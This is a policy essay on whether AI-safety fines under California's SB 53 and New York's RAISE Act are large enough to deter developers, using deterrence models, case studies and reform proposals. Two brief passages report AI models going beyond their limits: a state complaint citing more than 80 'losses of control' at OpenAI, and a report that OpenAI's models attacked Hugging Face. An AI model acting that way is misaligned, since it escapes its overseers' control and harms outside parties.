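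A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000) that, in the simplest case, a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment. Suppose skipping a safety assessment adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 billion, roughly the point at which both laws count property damage as catastrophic. The expected harm is $1 million, so if the state punishes half of violations, the fine should be $2 million. If the added chance is 1 in 100, the fine should be $20 million. Nobody can estimate those odds with much confidence, and a real catastrophe could cost far more than $1 billion.

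The model leaves out a lot, including the many managers who obey the law without calculating anything and others who misjudge their chances of getting caught. It is still useful for testing whether a company that did calculate would have a financial reason to comply.

### What skipping a safety assessment could be worth

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $70 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. It promises in its framework to get an outside assessment before every major release. The assessment would take a week, and a competitor is about to launch a similar model.

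The developer's weekly revenue is about $1.34 billion. Assume that releasing a week early is worth 1% of that, or $13.4 million, mostly from customers who would otherwise have chosen the competitor. If the state punishes half of such violations, the fine would have to exceed $26.8 million ($13.4 million ÷ 0.5), about 27 times California's maximum, to deter the early release.

If California and New York both treated the broken promise as a first violation, they could collect at most $2 million. With a 50% chance of being fined, the company would face an expected penalty of $1 million and still have a net gain of $12.4 million. At OpenAI's reported run rate of $50 billion, the gain before any penalty would be $9.6 million, and the fine would have to exceed about $19 million to outweigh it.

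Both assumptions are guesses, so the table shows how the necessary fine changes with them.

| Gain from the violation | State punishes 10% | State punishes 50% | State punishes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1 million | $200,000 | $111,000 |
| $13.4 million (1% of a week's revenue) | $134 million | $26.8 million | $14.9 million |
| $134 million (10% of a week's revenue) | $1.34 billion | $268 million | $149 million |

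The true gain could be well below 1%, because a week's delay postpones most sales instead of losing them, and the company has to pay for the computing that extra customers use. The gain could be larger in a close race, though. A punishment rate of 50% seems too high, because California does not appear to have sought an SB 53 penalty yet.

If the state punishes half of violations, a $1 million fine deters only those worth less than $500,000.

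The gain from skipping a safety step also depends on what other companies do. Bores argued in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that when competitors skip safety steps and get to market first, a company faces pressure to do the same. If every developer kept its promises, none would lose many customers by spending a week on an assessment. A smaller fine can therefore be enough once most companies comply. However, each company writes its own framework, and a competitor that never promised an outside assessment can release early without breaking the law.

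Counting violations differently would strengthen deterrence only if the count were high. In California, the attorney general would need 27 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, to exceed $26.8 million.

### Which duties are cheap to obey?

Whether a $1 million fine is enough depends mostly on which duty the developer violates. A transparency report might cost a large developer $100,000 in staff time, on top of testing it would have done anyway. The state would almost certainly notice a missing report, because anyone can check the developer's website. A $1 million fine would therefore be several times larger than needed to deter a developer from skipping the report.

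| Duty | What a company could gain by breaking it | Would the state notice? | Is $1 million enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or transparency report | Staff time, and perhaps avoiding embarrassment | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Send confidential summaries of internal risk | Staff time | Yes, if the receiving office keeps track | Probably |
| Report a critical safety incident | Avoiding an investigation and lawsuits | Only if someone talks or the harm is visible | Doubtful for a serious incident |
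| Make no misleading safety claims | Customers, investors or political support | Sometimes | Depends on the claim |
| Follow the company's own framework | Anything from staff time to weeks of extra sales | Often not, without inside evidence | Only for cheap commitments |

Incident reports are quick to write, but filing one could lead to a lawsuit under an older law with much larger remedies. A company deciding whether to hide an incident would compare the million-dollar fine with what an investigation might uncover. It would most want to hide the worst incidents, though these are harder to hide if people have died.

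The commitments in a developer's safety framework vary widely in cost. Naming the executive responsible for safety costs almost nothing. Protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service could cost many millions of dollars, and keeping a promise to withhold a dangerous model could cost all the revenue from that model. The maximum fine is the same for all of these commitments, so it does the least to deter developers from breaking the most expensive ones.

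### What happened with other fines

A small fine can increase the behaviour it penalises. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten private day-care centres in the Israeli city of Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres started charging 10 shekels (less than $3) per child when parents were more than ten minutes late to collect them. The number of late parents rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level. The four centres without a fine saw no such increase. When the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness did not fall back.

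Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. They also suggested that the fine may have shown parents that nothing worse would happen to them.

The second explanation carries over better to AI. Before SB 53, nobody knew what would happen if a developer broke its own safety policy. If the state collected $400,000 from the first company to do so and took no further action, other companies would learn what penalty to expect. But the day-care fine was automatic and private, whereas an attorney general has to file a public lawsuit to collect these penalties. A few hundred parents in one city are also weak evidence about corporations with large legal departments. The study shows that a small fine can deter less than no fine, but it doesn't establish that this one will.

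Research on companies suggests that deterrence depends more on enforcement than on the size of the fine. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. They compared laws, punishments, the work of regulatory agencies (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Only the combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The evidence for punishment alone was weaker.

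That result is discouraging for California, which has a law and a penalty but no inspections. New York will have a specialist office that can write rules, which is closer to the combination that worked. The studies mostly cover familiar problems such as pollution, and many could not randomly assign companies to different treatments. They also provide little evidence about an industry with about five companies, where officials could know each one well.

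New York City's law on hiring algorithms is the closest precedent, because it also relies on companies to publish documents about their AI. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias in the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation.

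For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without the documents is breaking the law or is exempt.

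The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints under the law in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators failed to route 75% of them correctly.

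A state can watch five frontier developers more easily than thousands of employers, and New York will publish a list of the developers that register. A missing transparency report would therefore attract attention that a missing hiring audit did not. But a breach of a developer's framework is as hard to see from outside as a biased hiring tool, and New York City's experience shows that a daily fine does little when officials wait for complaints. The city's fine could reach about $547,500 a year for a single tool, yet few employers seem to have feared it.

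### Costs other than the fine

A lawsuit could cost a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue far more than the resulting penalty.

Discovery may be the most unpleasant part of an enforcement case for a company. To show that the company broke its framework, the attorney general would demand test results, internal messages and testimony from safety staff. Some of this would become public at trial, and other states, customers and competitors could then use it. In California's investigation of OpenAI, the state's complaint has already made public, without a trial, the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control.

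Whether customers would punish a company is less clear, and two studies of stock prices suggest that it depends on who gets hurt. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examined 585 companies that US authorities had pursued for misstating their accounts, and found that they lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through all legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that polluters' losses in market value were about the size of their legal penalties, with little or no extra loss from damaged reputation.

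Investors and customers avoid a company that has cheated them, but they have less reason to avoid one that has harmed strangers. Breaking a safety framework looks more like pollution, since most of the people at risk are not customers, whereas a false statement about safety looks more like false financial accounts, especially if banks or hospitals bought the model because of it. The risk of reputational damage may therefore deter misleading statements more than it deters breaches of a framework.

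Publicity can still influence other companies. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied a US workplace-safety agency that issued press releases about employers whose penalties reached a cutoff of around $40,000. Johnson compared workplaces near employers just above and just below the cutoff, and found that similar workplaces nearby had 73% fewer violations in later inspections after a press release. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same result. The fines were modest, so a $1 million SB 53 penalty against one developer might worry the others more than the amount suggests. But AI companies already receive constant bad publicity, so another unfavourable headline might matter less to them than to a local factory.

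The timing of a case could matter more than its outcome for a company that is selling shares. US securities law makes a company liable to investors for material errors or omissions in its registration statement, which it files before a public offering. Investors usually don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A $1 million penalty is too small to be material to Anthropic, which has filed for an offering. But if the registration statement described safety commitments that the company was not keeping, and the share price fell when this became known, investors could claim their losses. A 1% fall would reduce the value of a $500 billion company by $5 billion.

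A court order could also cost a developer more than a fine. In the worked example, each week of delay costs $13.4 million, so an order that delayed a release by four weeks would cost about $54 million. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for such an order, but California is seeking one against OpenAI under older laws.

Under both penalty clauses, only the company can owe the fine, so executives have little to fear from them. This weakens deterrence, because a manager who skips a test to meet a deadline may get a bonus while shareholders pay the penalty. Other laws do reach individuals. Executives and directors who sign a misleading registration statement can be personally liable to investors unless they can show they took reasonable care. Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee its most important risks, though they seldom win. In *Marchand v.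 Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and a board that never asked whether the company was following its safety framework could face the same accusation.

These costs arise only if someone outside the company discovers the violation. They make the penalty larger but don't make detection more likely.

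### Are the fines enough, or a cost of doing business?

Some lawyers think the fines are large enough to deter violations. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage companies to comply early and document what they do. This view makes sense when the violation is a missing document. It is also plausible for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, whose managers would notice a $1 million fine.

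A better argument is that, if the legislature mainly wanted information, a fine only needs to be large enough to make companies publish, even if it wouldn't stop a dangerous release. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, while trusting companies to design their own safeguards. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

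But the evidence is useful only if it is true. A company that skips a test and doesn't disclose the omission leaves the state with a misleading record as well as an unsafe model. SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so the legislature evidently wanted developers to do more than publish them.

Critics argue that large companies will simply pay the fines. According to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), the maximum fine "may prove trivial" beside the companies' revenues and market values. The article puts more weight on the lack of private lawsuits, which leaves enforcement to an attorney general with hundreds of other priorities. In Becker's model, these objections concern both the probability of punishment and the size of the fine.

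An article on Lawfare, a law and national security website, similarly criticized the larger fines in New York's 2025 bill, arguing that a big laboratory might treat even a $10 million penalty as a cost of doing business, while the same amount could destroy a smaller one. The worked example supports the first point, since $10 million is less than the $13.4 million gain. The second doesn't apply to the enacted law, which cut the fine and exempted companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

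*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group expects enforcement "only in fairly egregious cases". Larger fines would not solve this detection problem.

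Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, wrote that his bill would ensure that "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners", according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. That article described the first version of the bill, which based fines on training costs. Those fines would have removed the incentive in the worked example if the developer had spent $1 billion on training. The enacted fine of $1 million would not remove it.

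Critics are more convincing when they argue that the fines are too small to make the largest developers keep expensive framework commitments, but defenders are more convincing when they argue that the fines are large enough to make developers produce the required documents. The two sides disagree largely about which of these the laws are meant to achieve.

### Could the fines make companies promise less?

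A company can avoid a fine for breaking its framework by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. For example, a framework might say "we will obtain an outside assessment before every major release". A lawyer could change this in a few hours to "we will consider an outside assessment where appropriate", and the company could then legally skip the assessment and keep the $13.4 million.

Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't consider the risk important. That is slightly too strong, because a framework must address ten topics, and one with a single line on each might not comply. A long framework full of noncommittal language would be much harder to challenge. The group also notes that a developer can drop a commitment by publishing an update. The developer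 must publish its reasons within 30 days, so critics can see what it dropped.

If breaking a promise can cost a company at most $1 million, its lawyers have little reason to insist on removing that promise from its safety framework, particularly when a strong framework helps to win customers. Raising the fine to $27 million would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to avoid making them. Without a minimum standard for what companies must promise, it is uncertain whether the larger fine would improve safety.

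Anthropic's policy changes illustrate this incentive, though it is hard to prove that the incentive caused them. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its older, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In February 2026, it rewrote the voluntary policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and adding regular public reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

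A company that feared fines might have done the same thing, but competition explains the change at least as well. The pledge was in the voluntary policy, so it is unclear whether breaking it could have led to a fine. California could argue that the pledge was enforceable, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. Anthropic would reply that it had clearly identified which document was its framework.

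OpenAI loosened its own policy in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, the earlier of the two laws. It added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Its 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a sentence it conceded was ambiguous, but there is no evidence that it wrote the sentence to avoid a fine. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its models attacked Hugging Face, so an incident can also lead a company to revise its commitments.

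Splitting promises between two documents could weaken the penalties more than vague wording does. A company could put its minimum commitments in the legally required framework and its ambitious ones in a voluntary policy, then publicize the policy. If it broke the policy, the attorney general's best claim might be that the company had misled people about how it manages risk. Unlike a claim for breaking the framework, that claim is subject to the good-faith exception.

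### Proposals to change the fines

California's latest proposals would change much of SB 53 but not its fines. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some ideas from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released their recommendations on 18 November. Neither his announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), nor the list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* includes a larger penalty.

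Several of the recommendations would make the existing fines more effective:

- Independent auditors would test models during training, development and deployment, and the state would license the auditors.
- Developers would report more kinds of incidents, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days for critical ones.
- Whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees.
- The state would set baseline safety standards, so a company could no longer escape a fine by promising very little.

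The first three would raise the probability of punishment. In the worked example, certain detection would cut the fine needed to deter the violation from $26.8 million to $13.4 million, which is still 13 times California's cap. Auditing works only if auditors report bad news about the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel suggested that the state consider having the state itself assign evaluations to auditors.

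The recommendations also include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in about $190 million a day, so a one-day shutdown of all its services would cost it far more than any fine under the current laws. But the state would use that power to stop a danger, not to punish a missing report or a skipped test, so a company that expected no emergency would have little reason to fear it.

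California lawmakers can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but did not mention fines.

Other proposals would change the amounts directly. The California Legislative Analyst's Office analyzed the most severe one, a proposed ballot initiative, in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). The initiative would create a commission that could fine a frontier AI company up to 20% of its California-derived revenue for certain violations. Executives could owe up to $1 million per violation for certain knowing breaches, and some willful conduct would be a felony punishable by two to six years in prison. Some private people and organizations could also sue.

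The table applies these designs and earlier ones to the developer in the worked example, assuming that the company spent $1 billion on training, all of it on one model, and earns 10% of its revenue in California.

| Design | Maximum for a first violation | Enough to exceed $26.8 million? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York today, combined | $2 million | No |
| New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 | $1 million a day | After 27 days |
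| New York's first RAISE bill, 5% of training costs | $50 million | Yes |
| California's SB 1047, 10% of training cost | $100 million | Yes, but only if the violation caused or threatened harm |
| Proposed California initiative, 20% of state revenue | $1.4 billion | Yes |

Daily fines work well for a missing report, because the company can stop them by publishing it. They fit a skipped pre-release test less well, because the company might have broken its promise only once, on the day of the release, unless the law said the violation continued until the company ran the test.

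A fine could also depend on what the company gained. US federal criminal law already allows fines of up to twice the gain from an offence. In the worked example, where the state punishes half of violations, the maximum fine would on average equal the gain. But Polinsky and Shavell, in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?* (1994), explained that if a court slightly underestimates the gain, the violation becomes profitable again, even when the harm is enormous. Courts would find it especially hard to calculate what a week's head start was worth to an AI company.

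Larger fines also give companies more reason to hide violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting* (1994), showed that a government can counter this by fining violators less if they report themselves. A company that expects a 50% chance of a $27 million fine should prefer to admit the violation and pay $13 million. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE guarantees a lower fine for confessing, although a judge or attorney general could offer leniency. Under current fines, the discount would be worth at most $1 million in California, which is unlikely to persuade a company to invite an investigation.
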